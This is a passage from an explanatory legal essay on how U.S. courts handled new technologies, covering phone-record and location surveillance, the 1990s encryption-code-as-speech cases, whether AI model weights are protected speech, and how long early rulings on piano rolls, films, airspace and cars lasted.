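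Congress responded in 1986 with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Police now need a court order for a pen register, but a judge must issue the order if a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. The act also set rules for obtaining stored messages and customer records, but required a warrant for only some of them.

### Everyone's calls

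In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Phone companies delivered records daily showing which numbers called which, when and for how long, and the agency kept them for five years. A secret surveillance court had first approved the program in 2006 and had renewed it 35 times. The court considered itself bound by the Baltimore robbery case. One of its judges reasoned that if one caller has no constitutional interest in the numbers dialed, a large group of callers has none either.

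Before the leak, people who feared surveillance could not challenge it, because they could not show that it had reached them. After the leak, two suits got past that problem. On December 16, 2013, Judge Richard Leon in Washington, D.C., ruled that the program was probably unconstitutional. He found that circumstances had become so unlike those of 1979 that the old precedent "simply does not apply". In that case, police had made one request about one suspect, Smith, and monitored him for days. The NSA held years of records, and companies now delivered everyone's records to it daily under a standing arrangement. People also used phones far more than in 1979, so their records revealed more about them.

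Eleven days later, Judge William Pauley in New York ruled the other way in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. He accepted that the data could reveal "a rich profile of every individual" and that the program, if unchecked, endangered everyone's civil liberties. But he held that the Supreme Court's ruling bound him, as Just Security's *Judge Pauley (SDNY) Rules NSA Bulk Telephony Metadata Program is Constitutional* reported. Phones had changed, but callers still gave phone companies the numbers they dialed, and a trial judge cannot set aside a Supreme Court decision that looks outdated.

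*The Constitutionality of the Bulk Telephony Metadata Program* sides with Pauley, noting Leon's concession that the information in a phone record has not changed over time. That is a fair objection to arguments based only on the number of people affected, but it works less well against arguments based on how long a period the records cover. Three days of one person's calls might show a threat to a robbery victim, while five years might show an illness, an affair and a change of religion.

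The disagreement is about how broadly to read the 1979 ruling. On the narrowest reading, it covers brief monitoring of a suspect's dialing, so Leon was entitled to treat his case as different. On the widest, it covers everything a customer gives a company, so Pauley had to follow it. The justices could have prevented the disagreement by including a caveat like the one they later wrote in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), which allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper but added that dragnet surveillance might call for different principles.

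The appeals never settled the constitutional question. In 2014 a phone company relied on Leon's ruling to challenge orders it had received, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected the challenge in its *Opinion and Order*. In May 2015 a federal appeals court reversed Pauley because the program went beyond what the statute allowed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them using specific search terms.

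The appeal court sent the case back to Leon because the plaintiffs were Verizon Wireless customers, and it was unclear whether the NSA had collected that company's records. Customers of the Verizon division named in a leaked order then joined as plaintiffs, and Leon ruled for them on November 9, less than three weeks before the program was due to end. The appeal court suspended his ruling a week later. One of its judges, Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that under the 1979 precedent collecting such records was not a search.

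### The case for the doctrine

The law professor Orin Kerr gave the best-known defense of the third-party doctrine in a 2009 Michigan Law Review article. He argued that before telephones and banks, a criminal usually had to do part of the work in public. A robber walked to meet an accomplice and carried the money away, and police could watch without a warrant. Someone who uses companies as go-betweens can do the same things without leaving home. If the companies' records had full constitutional protection, criminals could hide the part of a crime that used to be visible. In Kerr's view, the doctrine keeps the balance between privacy and policing roughly where it was.

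Kerr's second argument is that the rule is clear. If protection ends when a company receives information, an officer can tell in advance whether a warrant is necessary, whereas the officer would have to guess if protection depended on how private each record is or how freely the customer gave it. Kerr also points out that Congress can protect particular records by statute where the Constitution does not, as it did for bank customers.

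The argument about balance fits Smith's case well. He made threats by telephone that he might once have had to make in person, and police learned from the pen register roughly what a witness in the street would have seen. The argument fits bulk collection badly, because no police force could have watched everyone's meetings for five years. It is therefore possible to accept Kerr's defense of the rule without defending its use for bulk collection. The argument about clarity is harder to answer, as the Supreme Court's next cases showed.

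### Where a phone has been

A cell phone connects to nearby towers all day, and the phone company logs each connection. Police used these logs to place Timothy Carpenter near several store robberies. The 1986 act let them get the logs with a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

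Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the bank and phone-record cases rather than overruling them. He reasoned that location records reveal far more than a list of dialed numbers, and that people do not really "share" them because taking part in modern life requires a phone. The second argument resembles Marshall's 1979 dissent. Roberts called the decision narrow and left open whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant. Congress did not rewrite the 1986 act in response, so the protection for these records rests on the ruling.

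The Supreme Court returned to the open question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, after apparently talking on a cell phone outside. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around that time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed these to nine, whose movements they could follow inside and outside the area for a two-hour period. They then narrowed the nine to three, and Google supplied the names, including Okello Chatrie's.

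On June 29, 2026, the Court held that obtaining this data was a search, even though it covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, including Kavanaugh, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History feature. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged users to turn it on, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. She called Brandeis's dissent in the bootlegging case "famed and vindicated".

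| Records | Whose | How long | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialed from a home phone (1979) | One robbery suspect | A few days | No |
| Numbers, times and lengths of calls (2013) | Phone customers in bulk | Daily, kept for five years | Trial judges split |
| Location by cell tower, about 101 times a day (2018) | One robbery suspect | Seven days or more | Yes |
| Location within about 20 meters, every two minutes (2026) | 19 phones near a credit union | Up to two hours | Yes |

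The case was in some ways an unrepresentative test case. Google stopped keeping Location History on its own servers in 2025 and can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called a case about an obsolete procedure "an odd vehicle" for a statement about privacy in the digital age. The ruling may not help Chatrie. The justices sent the case back for the appeal court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* explains that they also left open whether the evidence is admissible because police relied on the warrant in good faith.

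The trial judge had found the warrant unconstitutional but still allowed the evidence it produced. Kerr was skeptical that the warrant was unconstitutional, and suggested on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that there might have been no search at all. The privacy training company TeachPrivacy described the third-party doctrine as dying slowly. In a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Gorsuch favored ending the doctrine. He argued that the data belonged to Chatrie just as a car still belongs to a driver who hands the keys to a valet, and asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people do on a smartphone.

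The bank and phone-record precedents remain good law for now. Under them, someone who pays by card beside a bank has no constitutional claim to privacy in the card company's record of the payment, even though the record shows where that person was. Alito asked which rule would cover location data from Apple Pay, and Kagan did not answer in her opinion.

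## What did the 1990s encryption cases decide about code and free speech?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the U.S. government treated encryption software as a weapon. The Arms Export Control Act let the President list "defense articles" that nobody could export without a license, and the list included software capable of keeping information secret, along with tanks, body armor and radar systems. American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign communications, and officials feared that the spread of good encryption would prevent this.

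The same act barred courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the list. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that an exporter's only real way into court was to claim a violation of a constitutional right. That is why judges heard a dispute about trade and espionage as a free speech case.

Two forms of software were central to the cases. Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C that trained people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

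### A book and a disk

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included source code for several encryption methods. The department told him on March 2 that the book was not on its list of defense articles that needed an export license. A week later Karn asked about a disk holding the same code, and the department classed it as a defense article. He lost two appeals within the department and sued.

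Karn's two requests isolated the question because they differed only in medium. He argued that people abroad could type in or scan the code from the book, and could already get the same methods on the internet.

Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), after complaining that the dispute belonged to the President and Congress. Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech. He applied a test the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a restriction is allowed if it serves an important government interest unrelated to the ideas expressed and limits speech no more than that interest requires. Officials controlled the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt messages, and Karn conceded that working from the book took more time and effort than using the disk. Richey refused to ask whether controlling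 the disk made any practical difference, because that would mean second-guessing the President's foreign policy.

At the end of 1996, while Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's list to a licensing system at the Commerce Department. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without settling the free-speech question.

### Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string of fixed length that is impractical to reverse. His program, Snuffle, showed how to build encryption out of any such function. It was fewer than four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the rules were absurd.

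The State Department told Bernstein he needed a license to publish his encryption code, an English version of its instructions, or even his academic paper on the method. He sued in February 1995, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. Bernstein added the new Commerce Department rules to his suit, and in August 1997 Patel struck those down too. Her order was on hold during the government's appeal.

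Under the Commerce rules, putting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the publisher kept foreigners out, but printed code was exempt. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal.

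On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a function. She noted that voice-controlled computers were coming, and that the government could not gain the power to censor spoken words merely because they could control a computer.

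Requiring a license before someone may speak is a prior restraint, the restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. The Supreme Court has required licensing systems to set short deadlines and allow prompt review by a judge, and it has forbidden them to give officials unlimited discretion. The encryption rules met none of these requirements. Fletcher called her holding narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she expressed no view on object code because nobody had offered evidence about it. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review might have survived her reasoning.

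The facts favored Bernstein. Snuffle was a scholar's demonstration that did not run, and his experts testified that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code. The government offered no contrary evidence because it argued that only the software's function mattered. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it, not discuss it. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own work but should not be able to strike down the rules for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged the force of Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. If the first plaintiff had been a company selling finished encryption software, Bright might have voted the other way.

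### How the best-known ruling lost its force

The government asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the court's judges agreed, and their order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The White House had announced two weeks earlier that it would relax the export rules, and the new version, published in January 2000, made it much easier to put source code online. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. The rehearing never took place, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog.

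Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002 a Justice Department lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, assured Patel that researchers working together at conferences did not have to notify the government whenever they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the suit in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he would return to court if officials started harassing security researchers.

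The best-known authority for treating code as speech is therefore not a precedent, though judges may still find it persuasive. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption, but that was only a trial judge's ruling.

If the Ninth Circuit had refused a rehearing, the panel's opinion would still have bound federal trial courts in nine western states when the government changed the rules. The government could then have asked the Supreme Court to erase the opinion, but *Bonner Mall*, the shopping-mall case, would have counted against the request.

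### A law teacher's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post encryption programs he had written for teaching, and he worried that the export rules might keep him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department whether the rules covered his programs and textbook. Officials replied that they covered four of his five programs. He could export the textbook's first chapter on paper, but he would need a license to export it electronically if it contained the controlled code.

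A trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that encryption code mainly performs a function. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote that programmers communicate through source code as musicians do through scores, even though most people cannot read a score. The First Amendment therefore protects source code. Judges then consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

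At that step the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way." Richey had declined to require such proof from the government in Karn's case. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech but found that the evidence did not settle whether it did here. Because the rules had just changed, he sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still bring his challenge.

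In *Junger*, the judges held that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling is binding precedent in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The judges did not strike down the export rules or discuss whether object code is speech.

### A key with a slogan on it

The Second Circuit went further in *Universal v Corley*, decided in November 2001, by applying the test as well as announcing it. Film studios encrypt DVDs to prevent copying, and a program called DeCSS could unlock them. The studios sued Eric Corley, who had posted DeCSS online, under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in tools for breaking such locks.

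The judges agreed that code can be speech, even object code, because experienced programmers can read it. A recipe is still speech even though it calls for an oven. But a cook has to read a recipe and decide to follow it, while a program can run at the click of a mouse. The judges therefore distinguished the information DeCSS gave a reader from the instructions it gave a computer. The law targeted only the instructions. They compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys carried a slogan.

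Corley lost because the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized copying, and he had not suggested any narrower way to stop a program that could spread around the world instantly. The judges also upheld an order against knowingly linking to other sites that offered DeCSS.

Only one of these appeal courts finished the free speech analysis, and it upheld the restriction. If code counts as speech, the government has to justify restricting it, but a court may accept the justification.

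### What changed the export rules?

No court order ended the encryption controls. Karn lost, Patel's order against the Commerce rules was on hold throughout, and the panel opinion in Bernstein's case lasted less than five months. Junger won his appeal only after the government had published the new rules.

The government faced other strong pressures to relax its export controls. Encryption software was already spreading, and the government had criminally investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for publishing some on the internet. Banning the export of software that foreigners can download does little except hurt domestic sellers. The National Association of Manufacturers, the security company RSA Data Security and a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies all joined amicus briefs in Bernstein's appeal. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives was sponsoring a bill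 to relax the controls.

The January 2000 rules also relaxed controls on commercial encryption products, which the 1999 opinion had not addressed. That suggests the government was responding mainly to trade and to the spread of the software. The lawsuits probably had more influence on the generous treatment of published source code, the subject on which the government had just lost an appeal. Through the litigation, Bernstein also won the right to publish his paper and, later, Coppolino's promises. We can't know what the government would have done without the lawsuits, so any division of the credit is partly a guess.

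The government never had to defend its rules through to a final ruling on appeal. It moved the licensing system just before Patel's December 1996 decision, relaxed it before the rehearing, and offered assurances when Patel was about to rule on what remained. Some of these changes had good policy reasons, but they had the same effect as a company settling its most dangerous cases.

### Are model weights speech?

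People now cite the encryption cases in arguments about artificial intelligence. An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards. A law requiring a license to publish weights would closely resemble the rule Bernstein challenged. One public comment cited the source-code cases to argue that restricting weights would "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue," an argument that a commentator on the website Lawfare quotes and rejects.

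The strongest case that the First Amendment protects model weights starts with how researchers use them. Fletcher noted that cryptographers publish source code partly so that others can compile and test it. Scientists likewise download weights to check another team's results, look for dangerous abilities and study what a model has learned, and a written description can't replace the weights for this work. *Corley* also supports protection, since the judges there thought it irrelevant how hard a work is to read. A digital recording of a song is a long string of numbers that means nothing to a person until a machine plays it, yet the First Amendment clearly covers the song.

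Developers can add that the numbers in a model's weights reflect their own choices. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that selecting training data, setting goals for a model's behavior and designing its guardrails are editorial decisions like a publisher's. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) points to Anthropic, whose employees write a "constitution" of values and train its Claude models on it. Barthold is writing about the text that models produce, and whether that text is speech is a separate dispute. But if training is a form of expression, the weights store the result.

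The strongest argument against protecting weights is that nobody writes them or reads them to learn an idea. Training software sets the numbers, and people need special tools to learn anything from them. The Lawfare commentator argues that source code is a language people use to communicate, while weights only instruct a machine. The comparison with a song also fails, because a recording contains what the musician chose to perform, while a model produces sentences its developer has never seen. Nelson's point about encryption applies even more strongly to weights, since most people who download a model want to use it.

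*Corley* would also weaken the case of a developer who persuaded a judge that weights are speech. A law against publishing models that can help people build biological weapons would target what the weights do, just as the ban on DeCSS targeted what that program did. Published weights can also spread instantly and are practically impossible to recall, and the same fact about DeCSS weighed most heavily against Corley.

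Whether a restriction on publishing model weights would survive in court may depend on the kind of law a government passes. A ban defined by a model's dangerous abilities would have a good chance of surviving under *Corley*. A license that officials could refuse for any reason would be much more vulnerable, provided the developer could show that publishing weights is closely enough connected to expression. The Supreme Court set the rules on deadlines, discretion and court review for such licenses, so they bind other courts even though the Bernstein opinion does not. If the developer won, the government might simply write a better licensing law. The government could also try to prove that publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, an exception it never invoked against Bernstein.

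### Gun files in New Jersey

No court appears to have ruled on whether AI model weights are speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines this as a separate constitutional question. The most closely related recent decision concerns guns.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun. The company argued that all computer code is speech.

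Judge Cheryl Krause rejected that argument for a unanimous panel in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The panel held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that anyone claiming its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. It told judges to consider what kind of code it is, who uses it and how, its intended audience, its purpose, and what it conveys, if anything. Purely functional code is not covered. Krause borrowed an example from Orin Kerr, the law professor who defended the third-party doctrine, that robbing a bank is not speech even though it may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one.

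Krause found the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* "nonetheless illuminating" because Fletcher had relied on evidence of how cryptographers actually used source code. She was less persuaded by *Junger*, which seemed to protect all source code because code could be used expressively. She thought Martin's comparison of code to music failed because a score has no purely functional use.

The company lost because its complaint did not describe what its files communicated or to whom. The complaint listed file types and asserted that each file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, but it declined. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code but made the outcome depend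 on how expressive judges find the code.

Under this test, a university laboratory that released a small model for other scientists to examine could probably describe an expressive use. A company that released weights for customers to build products with would find that harder. In the Sixth Circuit, either might argue from *Junger* that it is enough that weights can carry ideas between researchers, though that case concerned only source code.

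In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the justices requested a response, which the state filed on November 25, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case. If they take it, they will consider a question that affects all software, based on a complaint that does not explain what the disputed files contain.

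## How often does a first ruling fail to last?

The panel opinion that protected Daniel Bernstein's encryption code stopped being a precedent in less than five months. Even unanimous U.S. Supreme Court decisions may not last. Congress replaced one, about player pianos, in about a year, and another, about films, lasted 37 years.

### Piano rolls

A player piano plays from a roll of perforated paper, and air passing through the holes triggers each note. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos were in use in the United States in 1902, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year. The manufacturers did not pay the composers. White-Smith owned the copyright in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and sued the Apollo Company for selling rolls that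 played them.

The publisher argued that a roll copies the order of the notes, which is what a composer creates. Apollo argued that a roll is part of a machine. Justice William Day defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation." Most of the evidence showed that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as a musician reads sheet music, so Day held that rolls were not copies. He accepted that manufacturers might be using the music without paying for it, but thought that was a matter for Congress.

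Day also relied on earlier rulings that did not bind the Supreme Court. A federal judge in New England had ruled for a roll maker in 1888, and courts in Washington, D.C., and England had since reached similar results. Congress had amended the copyright law several times without mentioning mechanical music, and Day took its silence as acceptance. Oliver Wendell Holmes, by then a justice, reluctantly agreed. He thought anything that mechanically reproduces a tune ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should change the statute if it was too narrow.

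Congress was already working on a new copyright act, which it passed in March 1909. The act gave composers control over mechanical recordings of their music, subject to a compulsory license that let any company record a song for a royalty of two cents a copy once the composer had let another company record it. Day's definition of a copy lasted much longer than the result in the case, until Congress replaced it in 1976 with one that includes works people can perceive only with the help of a machine.

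The case also affected record makers, who had taken no part in it. Day noted that the publisher's argument would apply equally to phonograph records. *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), in The Talking Machine World, said the record makers had known nothing about the suit when it began "and cared less", but called the ruling one of great importance to them.

### Films

Ohio required distributors to submit films to a board of censors, which could approve only those of a "moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, argued that this violated the free speech clause of Ohio's constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915).

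Justice Joseph McKenna accepted that films could convey ideas, but he reasoned that the theater and the circus could too, and governments had long licensed theaters. He called showing films "a business pure and simple" and thought their attractiveness gave them a greater power for evil. He noted that in earlier cases upholding controls on films, nobody seemed to have thought that free speech was at stake. Like Day, he treated the fact that nobody had raised an argument before as a reason to reject it.

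The 1915 ruling lasted until 1952, when the Supreme Court decided *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson*. New York had revoked the license of *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant girl who believes her baby is the Christ child, because officials found it "sacrilegious". The film's distributor, Joseph Burstyn, sued. The Court held that the First Amendment protects films even though companies make them for profit, and it abandoned the parts of the 1915 opinion that conflicted with this holding.

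The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Burstyn v. Wilson (1952)* explains that Mutual had relied on Ohio's constitution because the Court did not apply the First Amendment's guarantees of speech and press to the states until 1925. Burstyn could therefore rely on the federal constitution. The Court issued no other opinion on film censorship in the 37 years between the two rulings. The big American studios had policed their own films under an industry code since the 1930s, which probably gave them less reason to fight the censors in court.

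### Who owns the sky?

Under an old common law maxim, whoever owned a piece of land also owned the sky above it. Taken literally, the maxim made every cross-country flight a trespass against thousands of farmers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 replaced the maxim by declaring the air free, and federal officials later claimed all airspace above 500 feet for the public.

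The U.S. Supreme Court did not reject the maxim until 1946, when it held in *United States v. Causby* that the maxim "has no place in the modern world." Military planes using a municipal airport had been flying low over the Causby family's chicken farm next door and lighting it up at night, which kept the family awake and made the land useless for chickens. The court still held, by five votes to two, that the government had to compensate the family, because such low flights amounted to taking a right over their land. A lower court had valued the loss at $2,000.

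Before aircraft, almost nobody had a reason to dispute who owned the air a thousand feet up, so how long the maxim lasted is not evidence that it was hard to change. Airlines could not operate unless the upper air was open, and landowners did not depend on owning it. Landowners kept some protection for the air they did use, just above their houses and fields.

### Frightened horses

In October 1898 Jonathan West drove a homemade steam carriage along a narrow street in Rochester, New York, toward a laundry's delivery wagon. The laundry's horse, tied to a thirty-pound weight, bolted. A city court awarded the laundry $17.45 for damage to the wagon and harness, and $25 for the horse, which the fright had supposedly made more nervous and so less valuable.

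A county judge threw out the award in *Nason v. West* (1900). The horse had run away twice before, and the judge thought a court could only guess what this scare had done to its "permanent psychic equipment." The judge also held that a careful driver is not liable merely because a new kind of vehicle frightens a horse, reasoning that the dangers of cars were temporary and the benefits to the public would be permanent.

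Eleven months later, a higher court restored the award on procedural grounds in *Mason v. West* (1901), where the laundry owners' name is spelled differently. At the time, a county judge could not reverse a city court just because the judge weighed disputed evidence differently. The appeal judges added that they did not mean to suggest cars were unlawful on the streets.

The legislature soon dealt with the problem. A 1901 law, amended in 1903, required New York drivers to stop when someone with a restless horse raised a hand, and to switch off the engine on request. In *Murphy v. Wait* (1905), a driver stopped once, then continued past a rearing horse, which overturned a wagon and injured a passenger. The appeal court held that a jury should decide whether the driver had been careless.

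Motor vehicles replaced horses in American cities in about ten years, and by 1912 New York had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages (Pearl, 2020, *Hands Off the Wheel*). Pearl argues that cost, convenience and consumer taste usually do more than law to bring about changes like this.

The California Supreme Court cited *Nason* in 1997, after a higher court had reversed it and cars had replaced horses on the roads. The case, *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co*, began in December 1991, when a garbage truck in Burbank was emptying a bin of bottles and cans beside a bridle path and a horse threw its rider, Darrell Parsons, onto the concrete. The court ruled for the garbage company. Chief Justice Ronald George began with locomotives, citing cases as early as 1845, and then used *Nason* as the main example for cars. He quoted its passage about temporary dangers and permanent benefits, and did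 not mention the reversal there.

Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, thought George had misread the old cases. In her view, they showed only that drivers were not automatically liable, and courts had usually let a jury decide whether a driver had taken enough care. She added that most states, including California, still have laws like New York's requiring drivers to slow down or stop for horses.

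This is at most a mild case of lock-in. Judges in 1900 were protecting a new machine from an old form of transport, and that reason no longer applies. But George also gave a reason that still does: people should be able to use helpful machines normally without paying for every fright the noise causes. He thought this argument had become stronger as horses became less important.

### How long the rulings lasted

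The table covers the best-known early rulings on online speech, privacy, encryption, recorded music, films and cars. It omits the sky maxim because no single ruling created it. The third column shows the main way each ruling influenced later law.

| Ruling | Year | Main influence | What ended or limited it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*: encryption source code is speech | 1999 | Borrowed reasoning | Withdrawn for rehearing, 1999 | Under 5 months |
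| *Stratton Oakmont*: Prodigy is a publisher | 1995 | Statute | Section 230, 1996 | Under 9 months |
| *Nason*: no liability for a horse's fright alone | 1900 | Borrowed reasoning | Reversed on appeal, 1901 | 11 months |
| *Roberson*: no right to privacy in New York | 1902 | Statute | Law on advertising and trade, 1903 | About 1 year; otherwise still stands |
| *White-Smith*: piano rolls are not copies | 1908 | Statute | Copyright Act of 1909 | About 1 year |
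| *Cubby*: CompuServe is a distributor | 1991 | Borrowed reasoning | Section 230, 1996 | 4 years |
| *Zeran*: no liability for ignoring complaints | 1997 | Borrowed reasoning | Suits over product design, from 2021 | 24 years; otherwise still followed |
| *Junger*: source code is speech | 2000 | Binding precedent | Nothing so far | 26 years and counting |
| *Mutual Film*: films are not protected speech | 1915 | Binding precedent | *Burstyn*, 1952 | 37 years |
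| *Olmstead*: wiretapping is not a search | 1928 | Binding precedent | *Katz*, 1967 | 39 years |
| *Smith*: dialed numbers are not private | 1979 | Binding precedent | *Carpenter*, 2018 | 39 years |

Five of the eleven rulings lost some or all of their effect within about a year, and five lasted more than twenty years. But these figures depend on the start and end dates chosen. Counting from the New England judge's decision in 1888, the piano-roll rule lasted 21 years. Congress restricted the use of wiretaps six years after *Olmstead* and regulated police access to dialed numbers seven years after *Smith*. If those statutes count as real limitations, two of the longest-lived rulings move to the middle of the table.

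### Why some rulings ended sooner

Most of the short-lived rulings had a legislature's attention. Congress was rewriting copyright law when Day ruled, and it was considering several bills on online indecency when Justice Ain ruled against Prodigy. The decision against Abigail Roberson caused an outcry in the newspapers. Adding a clause to a bill that is already moving can take weeks, while drafting a new law takes years.

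It also mattered whether a ruling rested on a constitution. The three rulings that lasted longest before a court abandoned or limited them, on films, wiretaps and dialed numbers, all rested on one. If a court holds that the Constitution does not protect something, the legislature can protect it by statute, but the court's reading still governs whatever the statute leaves out. The film ruling was unusual because it concerned Ohio's constitution, so Ohio's top court could have departed from it.

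*Zeran* interprets a statute and has still lasted 29 years, which suggests that who gains from a rule also matters. Internet companies built businesses on this one, and the people it hurts are scattered. But an industry's support did not save the piano-roll rule. Makers of rolls and instruments, including Wurlitzer, filed briefs defending it, while the composer Victor Herbert filed one against it. Both sides were organized, and each got something from the 1909 act. The 1915 film ruling went against an industry and still lasted for decades. A rule is probably safest when the people it hurts are too scattered to fight it or have adapted to it.

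When businesses have built on a rule, their reliance may affect how it ends more than whether it ends. Piano-roll makers had built a large trade on free music, and the compulsory license let them keep using music at a fixed price. Plaintiffs suing social media companies over design have likewise not challenged *Zeran*'s main holding, so websites can still rely on it for ordinary posts.

Another explanation is that the technology matters much more than the order of cases. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that the choice among the main standards of liability for injuries depends on how often a technology injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful the technology is. On that view, American courts would have required proof that a driver was careless whether or not *Nason* came first. George found that courts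 in many states agreed, which fits this explanation, but they would also have agreed if they had copied one another. Gifford's argument is about injuries, so it applies less to questions such as whether a piano roll is a copy.

Eleven rulings cannot show which of these explanations matters most, particularly since several of them often apply to the same case.

### How fast do precedents age?

Some researchers have counted citations to measure how precedents lose influence. William Landes and Richard Posner began this work in a 1976 article that treated precedents as a kind of capital, like machinery, whose value falls as society changes. They counted how often judges cited samples of federal decisions and found that citations declined as the decisions aged.

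Later work covers far more cases. *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) uses all 6,299 decisions the Court issued in its 1946 to 2004 terms, according to Lee Epstein's review for the law website Jotwell. The paper found that the Court cites its own decisions about 81 percent less often in their twentieth year than in their first. In the federal appeal courts the drop is about 85 percent. Epstein notes that much of the decline happens in the first couple of years.

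Black and Spriggs also tested why some precedents age faster and found that most of the likely reasons made almost no difference. Decisions about the Constitution aged at nearly the same rate as decisions about statutes. The political distance between the justices who made a decision and those now on the Court hardly mattered. Precedents aged more slowly if the Court had often interpreted them or if they were central to its other case law, but those effects mostly faded after about a decade.

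These results are evidence against the idea that most rulings stay influential for decades. They are weaker evidence about lock-in, because citations measure how often judges discuss a decision, not whether people still have to follow it. Judges have few occasions to cite a rule so clear that nobody sues over it. A citation also does not prove that a decision has any force, as *Nason* shows. And the studies cover every kind of Supreme Court decision, so they cannot show whether the first ruling on a new technology loses influence at a different rate from other rulings.

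### What would a full count need?

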